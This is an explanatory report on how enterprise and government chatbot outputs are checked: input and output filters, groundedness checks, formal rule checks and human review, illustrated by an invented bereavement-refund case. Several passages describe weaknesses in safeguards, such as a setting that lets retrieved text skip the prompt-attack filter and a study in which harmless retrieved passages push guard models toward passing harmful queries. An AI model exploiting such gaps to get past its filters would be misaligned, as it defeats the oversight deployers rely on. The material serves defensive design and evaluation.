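# Guardrails, verification and human oversight in enterprise and government AI

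## How the output of a deployed AI system is checked

Companies and public agencies use both automated checks and human oversight for AI systems that serve customers and claimants. The automated checks, called guardrails, run outside the model and block, change, flag or comment on an input, an output or an action. People read drafts before they go out, monitor figures for the whole service or handle complaints afterwards. The provider, which supplies the model or the cloud service, usually shares this work with the deployer, the organization that uses it on its own cases, such as an airline, bank or ministry.

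On September 29, 2026, the US government opened America.gov, a portal where people ask about federal services in plain language. It runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, and the government expects to add passport renewal and Medicare enrolment later in the year. Once a portal carries out transactions, a wrong answer can become a wrong decision. But a wrong answer can cost money even without a transaction. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, describes one such case in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026). An airline's chatbot told a customer something that contradicted the airline's bereavement policy. The airline did not honour the chatbot's claim, and a Canadian court made it pay the customer $812.02.

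### One refund request, from question to appeal

In an invented case similar to that one, a woman pays full price to fly to her father's funeral and afterwards asks the airline's chatbot whether she can get a partial refund. The correct answer is no, because the airline's written policy gives the bereavement discount only to people who apply before they fly.

Her message first goes through an input filter. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, a deployer on Amazon's cloud chooses the filter's policies, which can cover harmful content, forbidden topics, particular words, sensitive information and images. The service checks the message against all the chosen policies in parallel to save time. If one of them triggers, the customer gets a prewritten refusal, and the deployer pays for the filter but not for the model. The filter is meant to stop abuse, requests unrelated to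 the service, and prompt injection, which is text written to make a model ignore its instructions. A filter for violent content may also wrongly block the woman if she describes how her father died.

Amazon and the airline share responsibility for this step. Amazon maintains the models behind the filter, and the airline chooses the settings. Amazon updates those models automatically, so the filter may change after the airline has measured its errors, even if the settings stay the same. Amazon recommends that customers keep testing their guardrails.

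The model then writes a draft. Suppose the draft wrongly tells the woman she has 90 days after the flight to apply. The error arises at this step, and nothing here stops it. The provider is responsible for the model's general weaknesses and for disclosing them, and the airline is responsible for the instructions and data it gives the model.

An output filter applies the airline's policies to the draft. The deployer can block a reply or mask part of it, such as by replacing a card number with a placeholder. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* says the deployer can make this choice separately for inputs and outputs. The filter catches insults and leaked personal data, but it will pass the wrong 90-day deadline because the error is neither offensive nor private.

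Catching the deadline requires checking the draft against source documents. A second model, usually the provider's, does this by looking for statements that the airline's policy pages do not support. The airline supplies these pages and has to keep them current, because the check will approve an answer that matches an outdated policy still on file.

Some answers are wrong even though every document behind them is right. The model may quote the policy correctly but confuse the date of the application with the date of the flight. A rule check is meant to stop such errors. Amazon's version, Automated Reasoning checks, tests an answer against rules written in formal logic. The provider supplies the checking tool, but the deployer must make sure that the formal rules match its own policy.

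The deployer then decides whether to involve a person. The woman might add that she rang the airline before the flight and nobody answered, which the policy doesn't cover. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EDPS, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, gives a similar example from welfare, where a system that reviews benefit claims should alert an official, and hand over if necessary, when income records conflict with the income a claimant declared or when a claimant's hardship is undocumented. The EDPS also warns that a system can register high uncertainty and carry on regardless, unless its designers gave it an explicit way to hand over. How many cases to send to people depends on the resources a review takes and the harm from the errors it would prevent.

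The airline then sends the reply in its own name and is responsible for it. A log records the message, the draft, the result of each check and the name of anyone who approved the reply. The airline can use the log later to find errors that every check missed, or to explain one when it has to. Keeping the log is normally the deployer's job, even when the provider's software does the recording.

The last check is the woman herself, if she appeals. To do so, she needs to know why the airline refused, and the EDPS wants deployers to explain decisions well enough for people to understand, review and challenge them. The deployer has to hear the appeal. Appeals mostly reveal wrongful refusals, because travellers have no reason to complain when the chatbot wrongly pays them.

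### Who answers for which step

CoSAI proposes that every component of an AI system should have exactly one accountable party. It gives the example of an attack that uses prompt injection to get past a chatbot's guardrails and pull personal data from a connected database. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to prompt injection and for documenting it. The cloud platform is accountable for the isolation between customers that limits the damage. The application developer should have built the guardrails and access controls that keep the chatbot away from the data, and the deploying organisation should have classified the data, decided what the chatbot could reach and prepared for incidents. CoSAI expects these parties to blame one another if accountability isn't divided this way.

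Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* uses three layers instead: the platform with its built-in filters, the application with its data sources and configuration, and how people use the application. According to Microsoft, whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security, but in every deployment model customers must set up governance and oversight themselves, including review processes.

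Microsoft is a provider, so it has an interest in where that line runs, but the division fits the refund case fairly well. Amazon can improve a filter for all its customers at once, but it does not know this airline's bereavement policy and cannot decide whether an unanswered phone call should count. The same division holds in government. The National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026) reports that the agencies behind America.gov keep their statutory responsibilities and control of their records and systems, although the models come from Google and xAI.

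### Misses, false alarms and what lies between them

A check can make two kinds of error. A miss is a harmful or wrong item that the check lets through. A false alarm is a harmless or correct item that it blocks or refuses to approve. Both terms apply regardless of whether the answer favors the customer. If a check approves a chatbot's wrong answer about a refund, that is a miss whether the chatbot wrongly denied the refund or wrongly promised it.

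Two further measures are precision of approvals, the share of approved answers that are correct, and coverage, the share of cases settled without a person. The table uses invented counts to compare a lenient and a strict setting of the same check on 1,000 draft answers, 900 correct and 100 wrong. Every answer the check does not approve goes to a person.

| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
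| Correct and approved | 855 | 630 |
| Wrong but approved (misses) | 30 | 5 |
| Correct but not approved (false alarms) | 45 | 270 |
| Wrong and not approved | 70 | 95 |
| Precision of approvals | 855 ÷ 885 = 96.6% | 630 ÷ 635 = 99.2% |
| Coverage | 885 ÷ 1,000 = 88.5% | 635 ÷ 1,000 = 63.5% |

The strict setting removes 25 misses but adds 225 false alarms because most checks produce something like a score, and the scores of correct and wrong answers overlap. A correct answer in unusual wording may score lower than a wrong one that copies the policy's phrasing. Raising the threshold for approval therefore rejects more wrong answers but also more correct ones. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the deployer needs a check that better separates correct answers from wrong ones, for instance because it has better documents to compare against.

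A precision figure means little unless coverage is reported with it. A check that approved one obviously correct answer out of 1,000 and passed the rest to staff would have a precision of 100%.

Which error to prefer depends on how much harm each does and who bears it. The EDPS contrasts a bank that flags a legitimate payment as fraud, which annoys a customer, with a scan that misses breast cancer, which may kill the patient. In the refund case, the strict setting adds 250 reviews per 1,000 questions, or ten for every miss it prevents. That may well be too many for a modest refund, but perhaps not for a benefit that pays someone's rent.

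Putting several checks in a row, as the airline does, stops more wrong answers but also more correct ones, just as making a single check stricter would. If three checks each stop 5% of correct answers and let through 30% of wrong ones, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they stop about 14% of correct answers and let through under 3% of wrong ones. But if two of the checks rely on the same outdated policy page, they will pass the same wrong answer, and the second adds almost nothing.

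### In the loop, on the loop, and three meanings of oversight

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, described two kinds of human oversight of automated decisions in a framework for its examiners in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises them. A human in the loop reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it or any system acts on it, while a human on the loop monitors actively and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. At the airline, a clerk in the loop would approve each refund before the money moved, while a supervisor on the loop would watch refunds go out and could stop them.

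The OCC writes "super intelligence", or SI, because Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" in their non-statutory documents. MeriTalk reports that the White House wants the term to reflect the expanding capabilities of current systems. For now, the new term covers the same technologies as the old one does in the statute, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so it implies no particular level of capability.

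The OCC's framework, which creates no enforceable standards, suggests that banks might match the level of human involvement to the possible consequences, the system's autonomy, the volume of cases and how easily the outcome can be reversed. By that reasoning, a small airline refund suits a human on the loop, because the airline can correct a mistake the following week. A stopped benefit is harder to put right, because the claimant may have missed a rent payment before the mistake is corrected.

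Putting a person in the loop does not by itself guarantee effective oversight. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but the EDPS describes excessive workloads, poor training, no clear guidance on when to override and, in some offices, managers who discouraged or prohibited overrides.

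The word "oversight" causes more confusion than either of these terms because people use it for three activities. One is reviewing a case, as when a clerk looks at this woman's refund. Another is monitoring a system, as when an analyst samples last month's refunds or watches the rate of complaints. The EDPS accepts sampling when there are too many cases to review them all, but points out that the harm may already have happened by the time anyone looks, and that people outside the sample may never learn of an error in their case. But an analyst who monitors the system can see a pattern that isn't visible in any single case, such as a filter that blocks mourners.

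The remaining activity is deciding whether the institution should use the system at all. The OCC's framework assigns this decision to boards and senior managers, who may set the bank's risk appetite and authorise named people to approve a system at each stage of its life. The EDPS takes up a proposal by Laux (2023) that organisations should have to justify a deployment in a detailed report on its necessity, goals and expected outcomes.

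Doing one kind of check well does not make up for omitting another. In 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Reviewing grades one by one could have corrected individual results, but not settled whether past results at a student's school should count towards the grade. The EDPS similarly criticises organisations that deploy defective systems because they rely on human reviewers to catch the errors.

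### When the AI errs less often

As models improve and make fewer errors, the central question about human review is whether people need to review the AI's output less or whether review only becomes harder to do well.

The lenient column of the table gives a first idea of what changes. Suppose a better model gets 980 of the 1,000 answers right instead of 900, while the check still passes 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Misses fall from 30 to 6, and coverage rises from 88.5% to 93.7%. Staff now see 63 cases instead of 115. So far this is an argument for less review. However, 70 of the 115 cases were really wrong, and only 14 of the 63 are. A reviewer who used to correct three cases in five now corrects roughly one in five and spends the rest of the day confirming that the machine was right. (The arithmetic may flatter the check, since the errors that a better model still makes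 could be the ones that are hardest to spot.)

That change matters because people become less vigilant when errors are rare, which the EDPS calls a well-documented phenomenon among people who supervise automated systems. The EDPS also quotes Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which identified a deeper difficulty. Organisations install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working properly.

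Monitoring has a similar problem. With the older model, an analyst who checked 100 approved answers at random would find three or four wrong ones on average. With the better model, about half of such samples would contain no wrong answers, so the analyst would need a much larger sample to tell a system with six misses from one with none.

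## Filters and checks against source documents

A filter screens for content that the deployer never wants in a conversation, such as threats, card numbers or attempts to hijack the model. A groundedness check compares an answer with the documents it should be based on. The airline's filter can run before the model writes anything, but the groundedness check needs a draft answer and a policy page to compare it with.

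### How a filter reaches a verdict

The simplest filters match text exactly. A deployer can list words to block, such as the names of competitors, or write a pattern that matches its own booking numbers. These filters take little compute and are predictable, but a list of insults misses any that aren't on it.

Most other filters are classifiers, which are models that developers train on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. Many of them are themselves language models, usually called guard models. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, describe how theirs works. The guard model receives a message and has to start its reply with either "safe" or "unsafe". It gives each of these words a raw score, s for "safe" and u for "unsafe", and the filter converts the scores into a probability that the message is unsafe:

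p = e^u ÷ (e^s + e^u)

The filter flags the message if p reaches a threshold the deployer sets. For example, if s = 1.2 and u = 0.4, p is about 0.31, so the filter would flag the message at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.5.

Cloud services tend to offer a few named levels instead of this number. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a classifier that rates its confidence that a message falls into each of six categories: hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks. The ratings are none, low, medium and high. The deployer picks a filter strength for each category. At low strength the filter blocks only messages rated high confidence, and at high strength it also blocks those rated medium or low.

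Deployers define their own banned topics. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives the example of a bank that blocks questions and answers about illegal investment advice.

Finding personally identifiable information (PII) takes both patterns and classifiers. A pattern can find a passport number, but whether "Jordan" is a person or a country depends on the sentence. Amazon's filter therefore works better on full sentences than on single words, according to AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*. The filter does not inspect what the model passes to a tool or what the tool sends back. If the airline's chatbot sends the woman's email address to a refund system, the filter won't mask it, though it would in a reply. If the airline logs its model calls, the log also keeps her original, unmasked message.

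Filters for prompt attacks look for prompt injection, jailbreaks (attempts to get a model past its safety rules) and attempts to make the model reveal its instructions. An attack can come from the customer or from a web page or PDF that the chatbot retrieves. Whether the filter checks retrieved text can depend on how the developer has labelled it. For Amazon's groundedness check, the developer marks which text is the source and which is the customer's question. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, text with either mark skips all the other filters, including the one for prompt attacks, unless the developer adds a further mark. A developer who sets up the groundedness check can therefore switch off the input filter for that text without noticing.

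### What the four products offer

The table compares the guardrails of the three large cloud providers with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails. NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit rather than a hosted service, so the developer writes the rules that determine which checks run and what happens as a result.

| | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Microsoft Azure AI Content Safety | Google Cloud Model Armor | NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails |
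|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspects | Harmful text and images, banned topics, listed words, personal data, prompt attacks, support in source documents | Harmful content, prompt attacks, support in source documents | Harmful content, personal data, prompt attacks, malicious links, text inside PDFs | Whatever the developer's rules cover |
| Deployer sets | Strength for each category, separately for inputs and outputs; threshold for support | Severity at which to act; source documents | Confidence threshold for each filter; minimum settings for a project | The rules and the models behind them |
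| On a hit | Block, mask or only report | Report a grade; can rewrite unsupported text | Only log, or block | Whatever the rules prescribe |

The "high" filter setting is the strictest at Amazon but the most lenient at Google. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, "high" flags only high-confidence detections, while "low and above" flags anything suspicious. An airline that moved its chatbot from Amazon to Google and kept the filters on "high" would loosen all of them.

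Confidence is also different from severity. A classifier can assign a high probability that a remark is an insult even when the insult is mild. Microsoft grades harmful content by severity, so demeaning language about a group may count as medium, while explicit instructions for serious harm count as high. This difference could matter to the woman who describes how her father died. A filter that measures confidence may give a fatal crash a high probability of being violent, but one that measures severity is more likely to rate her account as mild.

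The deployer often has to decide what happens when a filter flags a message. Model Armor can work as a detector only, for any model on any cloud, and the developer's own code then has to block the message. Its integration with Vertex AI, Google's platform for running models, can block the message itself, according to Google Cloud. In June 2026, Amazon added a detect-only interface that returns numeric scores for severity and confidence. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) lists blocking, passing, retrying and logging as possible responses.

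Running a filter so that it detects but doesn't block is useful before launch. The deployer can run it on a few weeks of real traffic, read a sample of what it would have blocked, and count the false alarms before they affect customers. After launch, a filter that only detects protects people only if someone acts on its reports.

In a large organisation, one team may configure its chatbot more loosely than the rest. Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* describes minimum settings that Model Armor enforces whenever someone creates or changes a configuration, although an administrator can disable the minimums that a project inherits. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* notes that deployers cannot switch off the filter for child sexual abuse material.

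### Why most flags can be wrong

Most people who write to an airline or a ministry mean no harm, so even an accurate filter can flag more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a portal receives one million requests, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The filter catches 950 harmful requests and misses 50, but it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only 950 of its 10,940 flags (8.7%) are correct.

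If the portal blocks every request the filter flags, it refuses nearly 10,000 people with ordinary questions. If staff review the flagged requests instead, at one minute each, they spend about 182 hours to find 950 harmful ones.

The portal could block a request only if a second filter also flags it. If the second filter is equally good and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, about 1,000 flags remain and 90% of them are correct. However, misses roughly double, from 50 to 98, because a harmful request now gets through if either filter misses it. The second filter removes fewer false flags if it shares mistakes with the first.

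Flags also become less reliable as harm becomes rarer. If 100 requests in a million were harmful instead of 1,000, the same filter would raise 10,094 flags, of which 95 (under 1%) would be correct. The same thing happens to an output filter when the provider makes the underlying model safer, because harmful drafts become rarer but false alarms do not. A safer model is therefore a reason to retune the filter or to stop sending its flags to people.

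Benchmarks rarely reveal this problem because they contain a much larger share of harmful text than real traffic does. *Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) reports that 45% of the texts in the prompt-injection category were attacks in the data that the vendor FutureAGI collected for its guardrail. Researchers usually report an F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of flags that are right and the share of harmful items that the filter catches. The portal's filter would have an F1 score of 97% on a test set that is half harmful, but only 16% on the portal's own traffic.

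F1 scores can still rank filters that take the same test, but the rankings need careful interpretation. Wang and Li, who built OpenGuardrails, compared it with other guard models. On six sets of English prompts, NVIDIA's NemoGuard-8B averaged 84.2 and OpenGuardrails 87.1. On four sets of English responses, the gap was much larger, at 75.3 against 88.5. Most of that gap comes from a single set, on which OpenGuardrails scored 95.4 and no other model scored above 70.5. Without that set, the averages are about 81 and 86. The developers may have trained OpenGuardrails on similar data, which could explain its high score on that set. NemoGuard also did much worse in Chinese, averaging 65.1 on prompts, so English scores are a poor guide to how well a filter will work in a service that answers in several languages.

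The same comparison includes Qwen3Guard, a guard model from the Chinese developer of the Qwen models. The model has a strict mode that treats controversial content as unsafe and a loose mode that treats it as safe. For its largest version, switching from strict to loose raised the F1 score from 68.9 to 82.8 on one set of English prompts and lowered it from 91.4 to 76.0 on another. The model itself was the same in both modes. Switching had opposite effects because the people who labelled the two sets used different standards of harm, and a deployer's standard will differ from both.

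Some labels may be wrong. Avinash and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, relabel 48,218 texts, mostly from public safety datasets, and audited samples of the changes. About 21% of the labels changed, 9,738 from "failed" to "passed" and 341 the other way. The researchers found that many of the original labels rested on keywords and ignored the context. A filter that had learned to flag such keywords would have been marked correct on the old labels even when it raised false alarms. The 21% is a rough figure, because FutureAGI sells guardrails and the new labels are one model's judgments, which may be wrong. But errors on anything like this scale are bigger than the gaps between many of the guard models in Wang and Li's comparison.

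### When the filter also reads retrieved documents

A chatbot that answers from company documents retrieves passages that seem relevant and puts them into the same prompt as the customer's question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). This complicates filtering, because a filter that inspects the whole prompt has to check a short question surrounded by pages of other text.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding harmless passages to a guard model's input changes its verdict. It covered five guards: three versions of Meta's Llama Guard, and OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models instructed to act as guards. Each guard judged 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks twice, once with the query alone and once with five passages from English Wikipedia added. Because the passages were harmless, the correct verdict stayed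 the same. For the output check, eight language models wrote 54,179 responses to the queries, and the guards judged each response with and without the passages.

The added passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts on inputs and 8.4% on outputs, averaged over the five guards. On inputs, 72% of the changes were for the worse, meaning that a guard passed a harmful query it had flagged before. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable input guard. It changed 24% of its verdicts, and about nine in ten of those changes were toward missing harm. The outputs had no correct labels, so the researchers read 150 of the changed verdicts themselves and judged that 64% had gone from right to wrong. The sample is small, but it also suggests that most changes were for the worse.

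Length does not seem to be the main cause of the changed verdicts, because a single passage had most of the effect and adding more, up to ten, changed little. Passages chosen at random also changed verdicts, though most of the output guards were slightly less affected by them than by relevant ones. A different retrieval method reduced the changes but did not eliminate them.

She and colleagues also ran 1,569 harmless queries that resemble harmful ones. The input guards changed about 14% of their verdicts on these, but this time only a third of the changes were for the worse. So harmless documents pushed verdicts toward "safe" in both experiments, causing more misses on harmful queries and fewer false alarms on harmless ones. The effect is similar to an unintended switch to a more lenient setting, although a good many verdicts moved the other way.

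Simple remedies did not help much. Letting the larger gpt-oss model reason at length before its verdict reduced the changes by about 0.5 percentage points on inputs and 1.5 on outputs. The smaller model often reached its length limit while reasoning and gave no verdict in around 20% of cases. Instructing the guards to ignore the documents made several of them more stable, but for four of the five input guards, a larger share of the remaining changes was for the worse.

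The study used one collection of documents and did not test Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's filters, so its percentages don't apply to those products. It does suggest an easy precaution, which is to keep the documents away from the filter that checks the customer's message. AWS lets developers do this by marking the part of the prompt that the filter should inspect. The documents then need a separate scan for injected instructions, because otherwise nothing inspects them.

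### How a groundedness check works

Suppose the airline's chatbot drafts this reply to the woman: "I'm sorry for your loss. We offer a bereavement discount. You can apply up to 90 days after your flight. Please attach a death certificate." According to the policy page, the discount is only for people who apply before they fly, and the page doesn't mention a death certificate.

In the standard version of the check, software first splits the draft into separate claims. Each claim has to make sense on its own, so "You can apply up to 90 days after your flight" becomes "Passengers can apply for the bereavement discount up to 90 days after their flight." Without "for the bereavement discount", it would be unclear what the 90 days refer to.

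Then it looks for the passage that best matches each claim. Mistakes at this step are easy to overlook. If another page allows 90 days for refunds on cancelled flights, the check may use that page to support the claim, even though it's the wrong rule.

Next, a model scores how well each passage supports its claim. This can be a small model trained for entailment, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. Microsoft used one for Azure that labels a claim as entailed by the source, refuted by it, or neutral. In the example, the discount is entailed, the 90 days are refuted and the death certificate is neutral. Neutral claims are hard to handle because they may well be true. The airline may ask for a certificate and have said so on a page that the software didn't retrieve.

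The check then has to combine the scores into one decision. If a longer answer has ten claims, and nine score 0.98 while the wrong deadline scores 0.03, the average is 0.885, which passes a threshold of 0.7. Using the lowest score instead would stop this answer, but it would also stop many good answers that contain one unusual phrase. Amazon's service returns a single grounding score for the whole answer, and AWS does not explain in its guide to the check how the service calculates it. The deployer sets a threshold between 0 and 0.99, and the service blocks or reports answers that score lower.

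Amazon's check also gives a separate score for relevance, since an answer can be true to the source and still not address the question. If the source names the capitals of the UK and Japan and a customer asks about Japan, "The capital of UK is London" is grounded but irrelevant. The service processes a long answer in chunks and counts the whole answer as relevant if any chunk is relevant. When a chatbot displays its answer as it writes, the customer may read an irrelevant reply before the service marks it.

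Deployers can also set how literally a draft must follow the source. Amazon's Classic tier lowers the score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases. "I'm sorry for your loss" would probably lower a draft's score, because no policy page contains it. The newer Standard tier allows for reasoning and conversation, and AWS suggests 0.7 as a starting threshold for such uses. Classic is the default, however, and a later update that omits the tier setting switches the check back to it. Since the tiers can score the same answer differently, such an update could abruptly change the error rates.

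Language support is also limited. Microsoft's groundedness check supports only English. Amazon's Classic tier supports English, French and Spanish, while its Standard tier supports the same languages as that tier's content filters, up to 60 according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025). These limits may determine which product a benefits office can use if its claimants write in many languages.

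### A small model or a language model as judge

Instead of a small entailment model, the deployer can use a large language model to judge whether the documents support the answer. The large model can combine evidence from several passages and follow a conversation over many turns, which is difficult for a model that compares one claim with one passage. It can also generate an explanation of its verdict. But every answer then needs another call to a large model, which adds cost and delay.

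When Microsoft announced its entailment model in March 2024, it said that the usual practice of asking a language model to find ungrounded claims had missed too many of them. Microsoft was promoting its own product, and the comparison may no longer hold because today's language models are much stronger. Some deployers try both methods. Caylent, a cloud consultancy, evaluated a customer's chatbot with Amazon's grounding score and with Anthropic's Claude as judge.

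A judge model's approval, even from a strong judge, is weak grounds for releasing an answer that no person has reviewed. In *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications*, Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues (2026) built three business systems at the software company EPAM and used judges' scores to sort cases and set priorities. They gave more weight to fixed rules and to tests that run the output, and did not accept the scores as independent proof that an output was correct or as a reason to deploy a system. One reason for caution is that a judge may share the weaknesses of the model it checks, especially if both come from the same provider. If the chatbot misreads an ambiguous sentence in the policy, a similar judge may well misread it the same way.

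### Blocking or rewriting

When an answer fails the check, the deployer can block it, send it to a person or have software rewrite it. Microsoft offers rewriting as part of Azure's groundedness check. In Microsoft's example, the chatbot writes that the latest product is SuperWidget v2.1, but the source document has v2.2, so the service corrects the sentence to v2.2.

Rewriting spares the customer a refusal, but it makes false alarms more dangerous, because the customer gets a false answer that looks fine instead of having to wait or ask again. Suppose the company has released v2.2 but its document still names v2.1. If the chatbot gives the correct version, the service will change it to the old one. Microsoft does not promise that the rewritten text is accurate, and The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* describes the benefit as closer alignment with the underlying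 documents.

The deployer should log both the original draft and the rewritten one. Otherwise, an auditor who samples the sent replies cannot tell how often the model made errors and how often the rewriting did.

### How often groundedness checks are wrong

Little is public about how often the cloud providers' groundedness checks make errors. AWS explains the scores, thresholds and limits of its check in detail but gives no rate of misses or false alarms, and there do not seem to be any public independent measurements of the providers' checks from 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence is a benchmark that compares several groundedness methods with Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, which the next section covers.

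The error rate at a threshold of 0.7 depends on each airline's documents, its customers' questions and the model that writes the answers. The figure does not mean that 70% of the answers scoring just above it are correct, or that the check catches 70% of the wrong ones. AWS advises deployers to test their thresholds on their own data before they change tiers.

Like monitoring, such a test has few errors to work with. If the chatbot answers 98% of questions correctly, an airline that checks 1,000 answers by hand will find about 20 wrong ones. If the groundedness check approved 6 of those 20, the best estimate of its miss rate is 30%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 12% and 54%. False alarms are much easier to measure, because the same sample contains about 980 correct answers. The airline may therefore tune the check to annoy fewer customers while knowing very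 little about the errors that get through.

One way around this is to manufacture errors, for instance by taking correct answers and changing "before your flight" to "after your flight". A few hundred of these would narrow the estimate of the miss rate considerably. But manufactured errors may be easier to catch than the model's own mistakes, which tend to sound plausible, so the estimate would probably be too low.

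### Grounded answers that are still wrong

Even a check that always judged correctly whether a document supports an answer would approve some wrong answers, such as those that match an outdated policy. If on September 1 the airline stopped accepting applications after the flight but left the old page on file, an answer that promises 90 days to apply would still get an excellent score.

Adding the new page may not solve the problem, because Amazon's check combines all the documents it receives, and the old page may still support an outdated answer. A person who saw both pages would look at the dates, but the check can do this only if the dates are in the text and the model behind it takes them into account. AWS doesn't promise either. Microsoft tells its users to keep their source documents accurate and up to date, particularly in fields such as healthcare. For the airline, that means removing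 a policy page from the chatbot's files on the day the policy expires.

Omissions are harder to prevent. AWS's guide includes a fictional list of bank charges in which opening a checking account is free and keeping one costs $10 a month. If a customer asked what a checking account costs, a chatbot might reply, "There are no fees for opening a checking account." The list supports this reply, and the reply is relevant to the question, so it could pass both of Amazon's tests. But it would mislead the customer by leaving out the monthly fee.

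An answer about the woman's refund could go wrong in the same way. "We offer a discount to passengers who travel because of a death in the family" is true, but it leaves out that she had to apply before she flew. A groundedness check looks in the documents for support for each claim in the answer, so it doesn't check for conditions the answer leaves out.

To find the omission, a check would instead have to take each condition in the policy and look for it in the answer. A language model could do this, but most policies contain many conditions that don't apply to a given customer, and requiring all of them would raise constant false alarms or force the chatbot to repeat the whole page. Identifying the conditions that decide this customer's case takes rules rather than passages of text. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks are meant to supply such rules and can flag an answer that rests on unstated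 assumptions, but they only report the problem and leave the deployer to act on it, according to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*.

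## Proving an answer against written rules

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks test a chatbot's answers against the deployer's written rules. Language models translate the policy document into formal logic in advance, then translate each answer the chatbot drafts. A program called a solver works out whether the rules prove the answer, disprove it or do neither.

The solver's result is correct whenever the rules and the translated answer are correct. The weak point is the translation, which may contain errors because language models do it, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*.

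### From a policy page to logical rules

In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), nearly all of whom work at Amazon, explain how the service builds its rules. The software splits the document into passages, and a language model finds the statements in each passage that it can express in logic and turns them into variables and rules. Each variable has a type, such as a number or a true-or-false value, and an English description. If the model writes malformed logic, the software sends it back with the error message for repair. The software then combines the results, merging variables that seem to mean the same thing and renaming those that share a name but differ in meaning.

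The bereavement policy of the airline in the refund case might produce two rules:

- If a passenger travels because of a bereavement and applied before the flight, the passenger is eligible for the discount.
- If a passenger did not apply before the flight, the passenger is not eligible.

The airline needs both, but policy writers often leave out the exclusion. A sample AWS rule makes full-time employees with more than 12 months' service eligible for parental leave. If a chatbot tells someone that she qualifies after three months, its answer doesn't contradict that rule, which covers only people with longer service, even though any reader of the handbook would call the answer wrong. The solver can reject it only if another rule excludes everyone else.

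AWS calls the descriptions of the variables the most important factor in accurate translation. If a variable for length of service is described only as "How long the employee has worked", the models may not handle "2 years" correctly. A better description specifies that the value is in complete months and that 2 years should be converted to 24.

Experts can then vet the rules. A program checks for contradictory rules and variables that no rule uses. People who don't read logic can read the rules as "if … then …" sentences. Fixed templates produce these sentences, so no language model can introduce new errors. Since February 2026, the generated rules and variables have included references to the original document, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026).

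Experts can also test the rules in two ways. They can write a question and an answer, along with the verdict they expect. If the actual verdict differs, either the rules or the translation of the test could be wrong. Alternatively, the solver can generate a situation that the rules allow, such as a passenger who applied after the flight and still got the discount, and the expert judges whether it can really happen. This second test involves no translation, so if the expert says no, the rules are wrong.

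### From an answer to a claim

When the chatbot drafts an answer, language models translate the conversation into a premise P and a conclusion C. P contains the facts of the case, and C is what follows from them according to the draft. If the draft reads "You have already flown, but you can still apply for the discount", P is that the passenger did not apply before the flight and C is that she is eligible. A long answer may produce several pairs.

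To catch translation errors, the service has several models translate the same text independently (three in Amazon's tests). The solver then compares the translations by meaning, so "older than 65" and "not 65 or younger" count as the same. Each pair gets a confidence score:

confidence = translations that entail "if P then C" without ruling out P ÷ all translations

The words "without ruling out P" are necessary because a contradiction entails every statement in formal logic. Without them, a translation that ruled out the premise would support any conclusion.

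The strictest setting requires all three models to agree. If two models produce the claim that the woman is eligible and one produces the claim that she isn't, the scores are 2/3 and 1/3, and neither claim goes on to a verdict. Agreement does not prove that a translation is correct, however, because three models that mistranslate a sentence in the same way will also produce a score of 1.

### The verdicts

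The solver checks each claim that passes the threshold against the policy's rules, M. The table lists the possible results, with invented examples from the airline.

| Verdict | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | M and P entail C | "You applied before you flew to the funeral, so you can have the discount." |
| Invalid | M and P entail not-C | "You have already flown, but you can still apply." |
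| Satisfiable | M and P entail neither C nor not-C | "You flew to a funeral, so you can have the discount." |
| Impossible | M rules out P | The customer writes that she applied before the flight and also that she didn't. |
| Translation ambiguous | The models agree too little | "You can have it if you asked in time." |
| No translations | The policy has no variables for the text | A reply about baggage |
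| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long | A reply with hundreds of linked claims |

The solver has to check for an impossible premise before anything else, since such a premise would make every conclusion valid.

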